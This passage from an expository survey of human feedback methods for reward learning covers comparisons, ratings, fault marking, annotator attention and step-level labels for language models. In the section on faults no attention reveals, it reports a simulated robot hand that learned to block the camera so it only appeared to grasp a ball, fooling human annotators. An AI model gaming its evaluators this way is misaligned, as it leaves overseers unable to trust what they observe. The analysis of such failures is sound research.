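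How much the agent learns from comparisons also depends on which clips the annotator compares. Suppose 20 clips are in a row and the annotator compares each one only with its neighbours. To estimate how much better the first clip is than the last, an algorithm has to add up 19 uncertain differences, and their errors accumulate. If the annotator compares clips from all over the row, the algorithm can relate distant clips by adding far fewer differences, so less error accumulates.

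*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that, for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error is proportional to $d^2/n$ when the comparisons cover all pairs. If the items are arranged in a row and each is compared only with its neighbours, the error in the worst case is at least proportional to $d^3/n$. With 20 clips, a row could therefore need roughly 20 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Comparing every clip with one central clip avoids this. Experiments in which people judged circles, ages and distances generally agreed with the theory, with the row doing worst and the full set of pairs doing best.

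Pref-GUIDE's comparisons resemble such a row because they link only moments within five seconds of each other. Its reward model can partly make up for this by recognising similar behaviour at different times. Comparisons between separate episodes would link distant moments directly.

### Six kinds of simulated label

The theory compares labels under simplifying assumptions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* instead trains neural networks on six kinds of label, using the same ten tasks for each. Six of the tasks use simulated walking, running or swimming robots, one uses a robot arm, and three involve driving. A program generated all the labels from the tasks' true rewards and expert agents.

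For each task, the researchers took 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. The program then produced the labels as follows:

- For *ratings*, it divided the range of segment returns into ten equal intervals and gave each segment a score from 1 to 10.
- For *comparisons*, it preferred the segment with the higher return and left out pairs whose returns were very close.
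- For *demonstrations*, an expert agent acted from a saved starting point, and the reward model learned to prefer its behaviour to random behaviour.
- For *corrections*, an expert started from the same point as the original segment, and the program kept its attempt if it earned more.
- For *descriptions*, the program grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and reported the average reward of each.
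- For *descriptive preferences*, it compared two of these clusters.

The reward models learned to predict the numbers in ratings and descriptions, and to predict choices for the other four types. The researchers trained each model only once, before the agent started learning. They repeated the main experiments with five sets of labels.

When the labels had no errors, other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Both kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Agents trained on some label types matched the experts in three tasks, but in others, including the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

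The success of descriptions is not very surprising, because each one contains the average true reward of a small group of nearly identical steps, and 10,000 of them come close to a table of the reward function. A person would find it hard to put such numbers on abstract clusters. Comparisons had to convey the same function through choices between 50-step segments, so descriptions may have done better more because of their detail and access to the true reward than because they are a better way for people to give feedback.

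The researchers also added noise. For ratings, they drew errors from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Before the cut, its standard deviation was $\beta$ times the scale's range, and they studied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 3. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns and reversed the label if the order changed, so pairs with similar returns were mislabelled most often. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate human error, because people also misclick or misunderstand what they see.

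As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from descriptions lost less. The agents' performance was often surprisingly robust to the noise, and moderate noise sometimes improved it, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise kept the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between segments.

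Reward models that matched the true reward more closely didn't reliably produce better agents. Some models for the humanoid robot correlated weakly with the true reward but led to nearly expert performance, while models for Ant correlated strongly and led to mediocre agents. Comparing label types only by how well their reward models reproduce known rewards can therefore rank them wrongly.

Comparisons did have an advantage when labels were scarce. Agents trained on them kept more of their performance, while the performance of agents trained on ratings or descriptions dropped noticeably. But the program had computed the rating intervals and clusters from the full dataset before the researchers removed any labels. A system that started with little data would have to compute them differently, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

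Averaging the rewards predicted from all six label types worked as well as the best single type for HalfCheetah, a running robot. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type. In earlier trials with single-step labels, combinations improved when the researchers left out corrections, the worst-performing type. Adding another type of label can therefore make an agent worse if the algorithm weights all types equally.

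### Scores for whole episodes against comparisons of clips

Liu and colleagues' 2023 method turns scores into soft comparison labels. They tested it against PEBBLE on four simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Ant, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. A program gave each complete episode a score from 0 to 10 in proportion to its true return. For PEBBLE, the program compared pairs of 50-step clips and provided more than three times as many labels. The scoring method did at least as well as PEBBLE on every task, with three runs for each.

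That makes a score look at least three times as valuable as a comparison, but a score also covers more behaviour. Most episodes had 300 steps, while the two clips in a comparison have 100 steps in total. With three times as many labels, PEBBLE's annotator would have watched about as much behaviour as the scoring method's annotator. The experiment shows that scoring needed fewer labels, but not necessarily less viewing time.

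The program can also reuse scores in this method, because it stores every scored episode and can compare a new one with all the earlier ones. It can form 79,800 different pairs from 400 scores, whereas 400 direct comparisons provide only 400 pairs. The pairs are not independent, since one wrong score affects 399 of them, but they link episodes from the whole of training. This avoids the problem of the row of clips, provided that the annotator's standards stay the same, as a scripted annotator's always do.

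The method also chooses its data differently from PEBBLE. It selects episodes with a wide range of predicted returns for scoring, and it uses high-scoring episodes more often when it forms pairs. In tests with noisy scores, this way of forming pairs clearly beat both random selection and PEBBLE's entropy rule. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from how it selects data rather than from the scores.

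For the noise tests, Liu and colleagues added random errors with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8 to the scores and rounded the results to half points. The typical error was 0.6 or 0.9 points on the ten-point scale. This reduced the rank correlation with the correct scores to about 0.8 and 0.65, respectively. Ignoring ties, about 90% and 83% of pairs stayed in the right order.

At the lower noise level, performance dropped only slightly, and labels that reflected the size of the score difference worked better than yes-or-no labels on both tasks. At the higher level, labels that reflected size still helped with pressing the button but not with HalfCheetah. These tests did not include PEBBLE, so they don't show whether mistakes reduce performance more with scores or with direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues also tried the method with a few human users, who used about 300 scores to teach the robot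 arm to press the button.

The good results with scores are consistent with the 2017 experiment in which comparisons worked better than exact totals, because the reward model there had to predict the totals. Liu and colleagues used scores mainly to rank episodes, which gave them many pairs to compare without requiring the model to reproduce each number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used ratings as numerical targets, which may be one reason the ratings did worse than comparisons when labels were scarce.

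## What the annotator has to do

A simulated annotator labels an episode instantly and never loses concentration, but people have to watch what they judge. Two labels that count equally in a simulation can therefore take people very different amounts of time and attention. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that researchers often choose comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Studies with people support this assumption for some tasks and contradict it for others.

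### From watching to labelling

If the owner of the weaving car teaches it live, they have to watch without a break and decide within a fraction of a second whether the last move deserves praise, criticism or nothing. At step 7 the car changes lane for the third time and the owner recognises the fault, but by the time they press the button the car has moved on. They can't rewind to check what they saw. Their standard also tends to shift with the car's progress, as people's standards did in the virtual dog study.

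With a recording, the owner watches the whole drive, usually without knowing whether it contains a fault. They have to keep a standard in mind because there is no second drive to compare it with. When they notice the weaving, they go back to find where it starts. This is hard because the lane change at step 4 was harmless when it happened and became part of a fault only at step 7. Owners who object to the same weaving might mark steps 3 to 7, steps 4 to 7 or only step 7. If the method requires a reason, as ITERS does, the owner also has to work out what bothered them and put it in a form the program accepts.

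To compare two clips, the owner has to remember the first while watching the second, or divide their attention if the clips play side by side. They then have to make a single choice based on everything they noticed. Suppose the car weaves in one clip, while in the other it stays in lane but follows a lorry too closely. The owner has to decide which fault is worse, whereas with marking they could mark both without ranking them.

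Scoring a single clip is a simpler job. The annotator needs a standard, as in marking, but doesn't have to find the fault.

| Task | What the annotator watches | What they decide | What they need to know | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live teaching | The agent as it acts | Whether to react now, and how | What a good move looks like at this stage | Late presses, missed moments, shifting standards |
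| Marking a recording | A whole episode, with rewinding | Whether there is a fault, where it starts and ends, perhaps why | What counts as acceptable and, for a reason, what caused the fault | Overlooked faults, inconsistent boundaries, wrong reasons |
| Scoring a clip | One clip | Which class or number fits | What counts as acceptable and how to use the scale | Different scores for similar clips, overuse of one class |
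| Comparing clips | Two clips | Which is better overall | How to weigh one quality against another | Forgotten details, arbitrary choices between similar clips |

Both scoring problems in the table appeared in the study by Kharyal and colleagues. Some of the eight participants put a single trajectory in one of their classes, and people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Not all of these differences were mistakes, since people may care about qualities that the benchmark's reward leaves out.

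### The same people mark and compare

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had the same people do both marking and comparing, and measured the workload of each. They analysed data from 144 online workers, half of whom worked with the Lunar Lander game. Each of these 72 people gave four kinds of feedback, five times each, in varying order: flying the lander themselves, giving a video a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two videos, and selecting the best part of one video with a two-handled slider. The other 72 did similar tasks with image captions.

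In the lander task, marking took longer than any other kind of feedback, and comparing took longer than giving a thumbs up or down. People's ratings of mental effort on a nine-point scale followed the same order. People also found marking the most frustrating and the hardest to use. They ranked flying the lander first of the four kinds of feedback, followed by comparing, thumbs and marking. They preferred comparing to thumbs even though comparing was slower and took more effort.

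Another measure of workload gave different results. While answering, people pressed a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, and a slow reaction suggested that the main task left them little attention to spare. In the lander task, reaction times did not differ reliably between marking and comparing. In the caption task, where marking meant selecting the parts of an image that justified a caption, people reacted fastest while marking, although they rated it the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the slower tasks may have given people more time to attend to the circle.

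Marking faults may be easier than the study suggests. Its participants had to select the best part of every video, including those of failed landings, and the best part of a crash has no obvious beginning or end. The moment when the lander starts to tip over might be easier to find. A person looking for faults can also leave a good episode unmarked. But ITERS users may also have to give a reason, which the study's participants did not.

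The study didn't train an agent on the answers, so it doesn't show whether marks are worth the extra effort. They could be, because a mark can contain several times as much information as a comparison. But no published study appears to have collected both segment marks and comparisons from the same people for the same tasks and trained agents on each.

### Fourteen ratings or nine comparisons a minute

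The closest experiment that trained agents, in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), compares ratings of whole clips with pairwise comparisons. The 20 participants had no experience of the simulated robots they would teach. Seven taught a robot to run, seven taught one to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes calling single clips good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, with the two sessions in random order and a break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

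People took 4.3 seconds per rating (14.03 a minute) and 6.9 seconds per comparison (8.7 a minute), both longer than the clips. With the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. Still, people who compared clips got through about 17 a minute, while those who rated them got through 14, because each comparison covers two clips.

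In the questionnaires, people described comparing as more demanding and more discouraging than rating, and they felt they had taught the robot more successfully with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

To train the reward model on the ratings, the program sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return. If the person has called 70 of 100 clips bad, the program draws a line between the 70th and the 71st. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the clips the person called bad fall below the line and the others above it. This way, nobody has to specify in advance how strict a person is.

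Agents trained on ratings swam better than those trained on comparisons and ran about equally well. The only agent to end with a negative score was a running robot trained on one person's ratings. White and colleagues also compared the three most successful trainers for each of these tasks, and ratings did better on both. That result deserves less weight because the researchers selected the trainers by their success. Both methods taught the backflip, and the researchers thought the best backflip learned from ratings looked better.

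The speed of ratings is less of an advantage when most clips get the same rating. If 90% of clips are bad, as they may be early in training, a good-or-bad label provides at most 0.47 bits, so 14 labels a minute provide at most about 6.6 bits. Comparisons can provide up to 8.7 bits in the same time if their outcomes are hard to predict. White and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced ratings can harm learning. More classes might help. When one of the researchers rated clips of the running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. But ratings still don't distinguish between clips in the same class, so the researchers suggest starting with ratings and then refining the reward with comparisons.

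In the earlier experiments with circles, photographs and other simple items, comparing was faster than scoring, the opposite of what White and colleagues found. Viewing time may explain much of the difference. People can take in a second circle almost immediately, but they have to wait for a second clip to play. Choosing a number also takes more thought than choosing between good and bad. The study by Koppol and colleagues fits this explanation. For videos, comparing was slower than giving a thumbs up or down, but for captions it was not reliably slower. Which label is faster to give therefore depends on how long the behaviour takes to watch and how fine the scale is.

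### Comparing whole groups of clips

One decision can also cover many clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sorts clips by similarity and displays them as a ring of nested groups. The annotator selects two groups, watches their clips together, moves any that don't fit, and says which group is better. Coloured lines show earlier choices, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons on which several reward models disagree.

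If one group has eight clips and the other has five, a single decision could produce 40 pairs. The program uses only eight, enough to include every clip at least once. Agents trained on all the pairs often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used this tool and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated hopping robot. They had half an hour to learn both tools, then spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each, in three-minute rounds. The researchers varied the order of the tools and told participants to judge the robot mainly on moving to the right, using height to break ties.

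| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained agents | 648 | 1043 |
| Sessions with the better agent | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |

People produced 86.7% more preferences with groups. The difference in reward is large, but Kompatscher and colleagues had only ten participants and don't claim it is statistically significant. The lower error rate may be partly due to which clips people chose to compare, since a group of good hops and a group of falls are easier to rank than two similar hops. A mistake about a group also does more harm, because it can produce several wrong labels at once.

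The experts rated the group tool as more efficient and useful but found the pairwise tool easier to use. The participant who trained the best agent said that the group tool let them make more comparisons and choose better videos, but was "more cognitively demanding". The group tool therefore produced more labels per minute but required more mental work. The experts used each tool for only 21 minutes, which is too short to show how tiring it would become over a day.

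Simulations help separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of choosing them. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences, groups selected by a program produced worse agents than pairs did. Groups selected to cover the full range from bad to good behaviour did slightly better than pairs, but not reliably. The advantage of groups therefore seems to come from getting more labels in the same time and from letting people look for useful contrasts. The simulated annotator had an unfair advantage in finding such contrasts because it had access to the true returns.

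Even for ordinary pairs, the choice of clips may affect how hard people have to work. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), people chose between robot trajectories drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, and the researchers varied how a program selected the pairs. The median workload score on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about the demands of a task, was 1.83 for the new selection method and 2.33 and 2.67 for two others. Individual scores varied by more than these differences, so the effect on any one person may be small.

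### Adding a reason to a comparison

Unlike a mark with a reason, a comparison alone doesn't show where the fault is or which feature matters, but the annotator can explain their choice. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) describes a method that uses such explanations to find the important part of a clip.

Suppose the car's owner picks the smooth drive and types "it stayed in its lane". A language model chooses the relevant feature, sideways movement, from a list the designer supplied, and records that the owner approved and that the value was low. The program then searches the chosen clip for the stretch with the least sideways movement and marks it as positive. If the owner had complained about something in the chosen clip, the program would have created a negative mark instead.

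The reward model learns from the choice and the marks together. With signs that match the description by Holk and colleagues, and leaving out a discount for earlier steps, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{comparison}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{t \in \text{good stretch}} \hat{r}_t + \alpha_- \sum_{t \in \text{bad stretch}} \hat{r}_t$$

The weights $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ determine how much the marks count. Minimising this loss raises the predicted reward in good stretches and lowers it in bad ones.

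In the test with people, two groups of 20 online workers watched videos of a robot finding its way past three people to a goal. Each worker answered 20 questions about which of two videos they preferred, imagining themselves as the people in the robot's way. One group could add a reason and did so for 61% of its choices. The robot trained on that group's answers reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

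Giving reasons made each comparison more useful, but typing them took time. Holk and colleagues don't report the time per answer or the workload, so it is unclear whether the reasons were worth the extra time. When the researchers checked the language model against a human reader, 11.5% of the features it identified were ones the annotator hadn't mentioned. Where the model and the reader identified the same feature, their readings of whether the annotator approved of it differed in 13% of cases, and a mistake there can penalise the agent for behaviour the annotator praised.

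These marks are also less detailed than those a person places by hand. The program searches only the chosen clip, so the three lane changes in the rejected drive would remain unmarked. It finds one stretch per feature, even if the same fault occurs twice. It also can't represent "three lane changes in five steps" unless the designer has listed that feature.

Another option is to ask directly about features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) tested this with a game in which people chose between mushrooms, and some participants also stated preferences about the mushrooms' features or described them in words. Everyone received a formula for tastiness, so they knew the reasons for a choice before making it. The car's owner would first have to work out why one drive felt worse.

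The annotator can also describe a change in words instead of comparing two clips. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one trajectory and says how it should change, for instance "move farther from the stove". The program represents the trajectory and the sentence as lists of numbers, $\phi$ and $\psi$, in a shared space, and their sum $\phi + \psi$ represents an imagined trajectory with the requested change. The reward model learns to give this imagined trajectory a higher reward than the real one. It also learns to rank it above trajectories changed in other ways, because the person could have asked for those changes and didn't.

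Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without touching a pan, answering 20 questions by typing a sentence about one trajectory and 20 by choosing between two. Typing took 11.3% less time on average, though the time varied more. Participants also gave better ratings to the behaviour learned from their sentences. Nine of them called the language method time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and only six found the language method convenient.

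The same ten people had already practised giving language feedback in an earlier study, which may have favoured that method. The method also had to be trained first on 321 robot trajectories and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. A sentence such as "change lanes less often" shows how to improve, which a mark does not, but it applies to the whole drive and doesn't identify particular steps, such as 3 to 7.

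In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the explanation goes from the robot to the annotator instead. The robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies qualities that the person didn't demonstrate consistently, such as how far to keep a coffee cup from people. It then asks the annotator to compare trajectories that differ in one of these qualities and tells them to focus on it.

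Twelve people each tried four versions, covering every combination of with and without these explanations and the targeted choice of questions. In each version, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Both additions helped the robot recover the intended reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also lowered the NASA-TLX workload and made the questions easier to answer, while the targeted choice of questions had no effect on workload. Still, people's rankings of the four versions did not differ reliably. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the quality the robot had named, and another preferred to balance all the qualities without guidance.

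Telling people what to look at can limit what they teach. In simulations, annotators who considered only the quality they were told to look at helped the robot at first, but their answers didn't show how to trade that quality off against the others. When the robot was uncertain about just one quality, its performance later declined. In the user study, the robot had correct information about which quality it had yet to learn, but a real robot could direct people's attention to the wrong thing.

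These methods provide some of the information that marks do. Reasons can identify the feature, and *PREDILECT* can estimate a location, but none of the studies compared the result with marks that people placed themselves. Guan and colleagues' test of boxes drawn around cars and lanes is still the best evidence that people can give reasons with little extra effort, but it depended on software that did most of the drawing.

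### When attention runs short

An annotator who chooses each of two clips half the time may find them equally good, or may have missed the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\,\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, and $\beta$ measures how much attention they give to it. $\eta$ represents habits unrelated to that difference, such as a tendency to pick the first clip. In the standard model, $\eta$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1 for every pair.

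Suppose one pair differs by 0.2 and gets full attention ($\beta = 1$), while another differs by 2 but gets hardly any ($\beta = 0.1$). With $\eta = 0$, the annotator picks the better clip with probability $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$ in both cases. A reward model trained only on the choices will estimate the second difference to be as small as the first, although it is ten times as large.

When attention is low, the information in each answer grows with the square of $\beta$. If two clips differ by 1, the annotator picks the better one 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.4$ and about 55% at $\beta = 0.2$. The lead over chance halves, but the random variation stays the same. For the expected lead to be twice its typical random error, you need about 100 answers at $\beta = 0.4$ and 400 at $\beta = 0.2$. An annotator who works half as fast but with twice the attention would therefore give the reward model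 about twice as much information per hour. Several of these studies count comparisons per minute, which can favour fast work over slower, more informative work.

Distraction may do less harm when an annotator marks faults than when they compare trajectories. An annotator who notices only half as many faults as before, but never marks good behaviour, needs to watch about twice as many episodes to place the same number of marks, not four times as many. In a comparison, an annotator who misses the difference still has to choose, and these arbitrary choices make the informative ones harder to detect. Marking loses this advantage if distracted annotators also mark harmless stretches, or if the program treats every unmarked stretch as good. Xing's analysis covers only comparisons, and no experiment appears to have tested how distraction affects marking.

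Uneven attention can cause a problem that more answers don't solve. Xing gives a numerical example that could apply to three drives by the owner's car. In drive A, with a true value of 2, the car changes lane repeatedly to give a cyclist room. In drive B, with a value of 1, it stays in its lane, and in drive C, with a value of 0, it weaves for no reason. Weaving is easy to spot when compared with driving straight, but the cyclist is easy to miss.

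| Pair | True difference | Attention $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

For every pair, most answers are correct. But if a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. Drive B scores highest because its obvious advantage over C counts for more than A's less visible advantages over B and C. An agent trained on these scores would learn to stay in its lane when it should make room for the cyclist.

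No set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities in the table, so researchers can look for the problem in real data by checking for inconsistencies like this one. Xing found such inconsistencies, beyond what chance would produce, in people's votes on chatbot answers. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could people wanting different things. Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't help if people still overlook the cyclist. An explanation like the one Merker and colleagues' robot gives could help, provided somebody knows the cyclist matters.

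### What no amount of attention reveals

Even a careful viewer cannot see some faults. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to teach a simulated hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball.

Comparisons can reward such a trick. If one clip shows the hand missing the ball and the other shows the apparent grasp, the annotator will choose the trick. Their answer raises the predicted reward for it, and the agent will repeat it. A "can't tell" button doesn't help, because the annotator believes the grasp is real.

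An annotator who marks only faults would leave the apparent grasp unmarked, so no label would raise its reward. If the written reward depends on actually lifting the ball, the trick still earns nothing. But when every visible miss is marked, the agent scores better by faking a grasp than by missing, so penalties can also push it towards faults that people can't see. Positive marks, like those in the Playhouse, would reward the trick as directly as a comparison does.

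The length of the recording also matters. A clip of one or two seconds may end just after the hand closes in front of the ball, which can look like a grasp. A whole episode may also show the hand rising while the ball stays on the table, and an annotator who marks recordings can then rewind and correct their first impression. People could also compare whole episodes, but that would take much longer. A comparison has an advantage if one clip shows a real grasp, because the contrast may draw attention to something odd about the other.

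Annotators seem more likely to be deceived in this way when they compare short clips than when they mark faults in full episodes. This conclusion is based on how the methods work, since no study appears to have tested both on the same hidden faults. With either method, an annotator would have needed a force reading next to the picture to notice that the care robot was pressing too hard on a patient's arm.

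Some behaviour never reaches the annotator. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated trajectories because a real robot can't safely carry out whatever a program proposes. A robot with a safety filter would show only acceptable behaviour, and they cite evidence that reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Marking has the same problem, since annotators can't mark a fault that the filter has prevented.

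## Marking errors and comparing answers in language models

A language model can answer the same prompt (the text a user gives it) twice within seconds. The question, the context and the model are the same both times, so a person comparing the answers judges only the answers. This largely explains why comparison became the standard human label for language models. Someone reading two summaries of one article can pick the better one without deciding how hard the article was to summarise or what score a good summary deserves. DeepMind lacked this advantage in the Playhouse, where episodes were too different to compare.

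Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards and can't be learned from comparisons. A missing constant of this kind can be disastrous for a car that can end its drive by crashing, but it does no harm in a language model, which has to answer whatever prompt it gets.

When people label answers to train a reward model, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public ranking of chatbots based on 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, in which each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ answers would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but a typical dataset has only $N/2$. Training still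 works because the reward model computes its score from features of the text, so a comparison between two answers also provides evidence about similar answers.

### Learning from one answer at a time

Most people who use a chatbot see one answer and, at best, click a thumb up or down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on such labels without pairs and without a separate reward model. It starts from how much more probable an answer $y$ has become since training began:

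$$r = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before. Let $z_0$ be the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. Leaving out weights that balance the two kinds of label, the losses are

$$\text{loss}_{\text{up}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big), \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{down}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)$$

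where $\beta$ is a fixed number. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $z_0 = 0.5$, and an answer has become about seven times as probable as before, so $r = 2$. If it has a thumbs up, the loss is 0.18. With a thumbs down, the loss is 0.82, and training makes the answer less probable.

The average $z_0$ provides the zero point that comparisons lack, and it changes with the model, much as the average value $V^\pi(s)$ in the definition of the advantage changes with the policy. The curve also flattens at both ends, so approval of an answer to which the model assigns an extremely low probability hardly affects training. This limits the harm from a mistaken click, but it also means that the model learns little from a correct label on a difficult prompt.

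Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. However, much of their data came from existing comparisons, which they split by labelling the winner "good" and the loser "bad". An excellent answer that lost to another excellent answer was therefore labelled bad, although a person giving each answer a separate thumbs up or down would probably have approved of both.

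Sun and colleagues make a more general argument for classifying single answers. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, and the exact differences in reward don't matter. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison can provide such a ranking. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, each meets the other two equally often, and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes:

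| True reward | Chance of winning | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −1.67 |
| 1 | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 2.40 |

The log-odds stretch the distances but keep the order. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of reward model in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, and the results supported classifiers as a workable alternative. Using a classifier changes what the algorithm does with the labels, but an annotator still has to compare two answers and pick a winner.

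They also find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts can teach the reward model more. Their analysis assumes that an annotator's errors follow the same distribution for every pair of answers. This is doubtful when one answer explains a tax form and the other is a love poem. People may find such a choice almost meaningless, so the statistical gain could easily disappear with human labels.

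### The first wrong step in a sum

Comparing two long solutions to a maths problem doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), written when school arithmetic was still hard for language models, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake in a model's solution. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right answer. The annotators also saw the problem and a reference solution.

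One mark labels every step of a solution, because the steps before the marked one count as correct, and the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect. Marks on 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 step labels, about six per solution. The researchers trained a *process reward model* on these labels to predict after each step whether everything so far is correct. For comparison, they trained an *outcome reward model*, which gives every step of a solution the same label, depending on whether the final answer is right. A program can check the final answer without human marking.

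They used both models to choose among 96 solutions to a problem, and also for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning with the process reward model, the language model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and this repeated until the solution was complete. The language model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way.

The researchers counted both wrong final answers and *trace errors*, which are wrong steps in solutions whose final answer is right. In one problem, a boat took on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet. The model wrote 0.2 litres for every 10 feet but still reached the correct total.

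| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then learning from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
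| Imitation, then learning from process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded only for the final answer still produced many faulty solutions. But among models that had first imitated human solutions, marks made hardly any difference, and the remaining gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. The outcome reward model had already learned most of what the marks could teach. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may hold only for such simple problems.

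Marking also needed skilled people. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them. On problems that the model usually got wrong, the rest agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Agreement was much weaker on solutions with correct final answers, where marks are most valuable because an answer check misses any faults. Raters gave the same verdict on the whole solution in 87% of cases, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.34.

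Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their annotators rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, meaning correct but making no progress. In the first phase, a program continued each solution from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Annotators could write a step themselves when every suggestion was wrong. Many solutions then contained long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, annotators received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

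The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model. A reward model that chooses well among ordinary solutions can still contain loopholes that an agent would find by maximising the model's score, as happened with the frozen reward models in Atari.

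Both studies compared marks with automatic checks of the final answer, so they don't show how many pairwise comparisons a mark is worth, or whether marking errors or comparing answers takes a person longer.

### Errors marked in long answers

An essay or explanation has no final answer to check, and it can be wrong in several unrelated ways. Wu, Hu and colleagues addressed this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Annotators read long answers to factual questions, highlighted the faulty spans of text and labelled each with an error type, such as irrelevant, repetitive or false. They also recorded missing information.

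The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. One scored short stretches for relevance, another scored sentences for accuracy, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. During reinforcement learning, the language model received each score at the end of the text it referred to, multiplied by a weight for that error type:

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k\,R_k(\text{unit of type } k \text{ that ends at } t)$$

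If a false sentence appears early in an answer, the language model receives a penalty at the end of that sentence, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons would give one score for the entire answer. In the reported tests, training with these penalties led to fewer errors than training on comparisons.

Annotators who mark spans also don't have to decide how bad rambling is compared with a factual mistake, because the designer sets the weight for each type of error afterwards. Wu and colleagues found that a higher weight on relevance produced shorter answers. But if the designer chooses the weights badly, the reward will be misspecified.

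### Machines take over the step labels

Since then, researchers have mostly looked for step labels that don't require people. The usual automatic method, Math-Shepherd, tests a step by letting a model finish the solution from there many times. *Athena* (2025) gives the formula for the label of step $i$, which is the share of $T$ attempts whose final answer $y_j$ matches the correct answer $y^*$:

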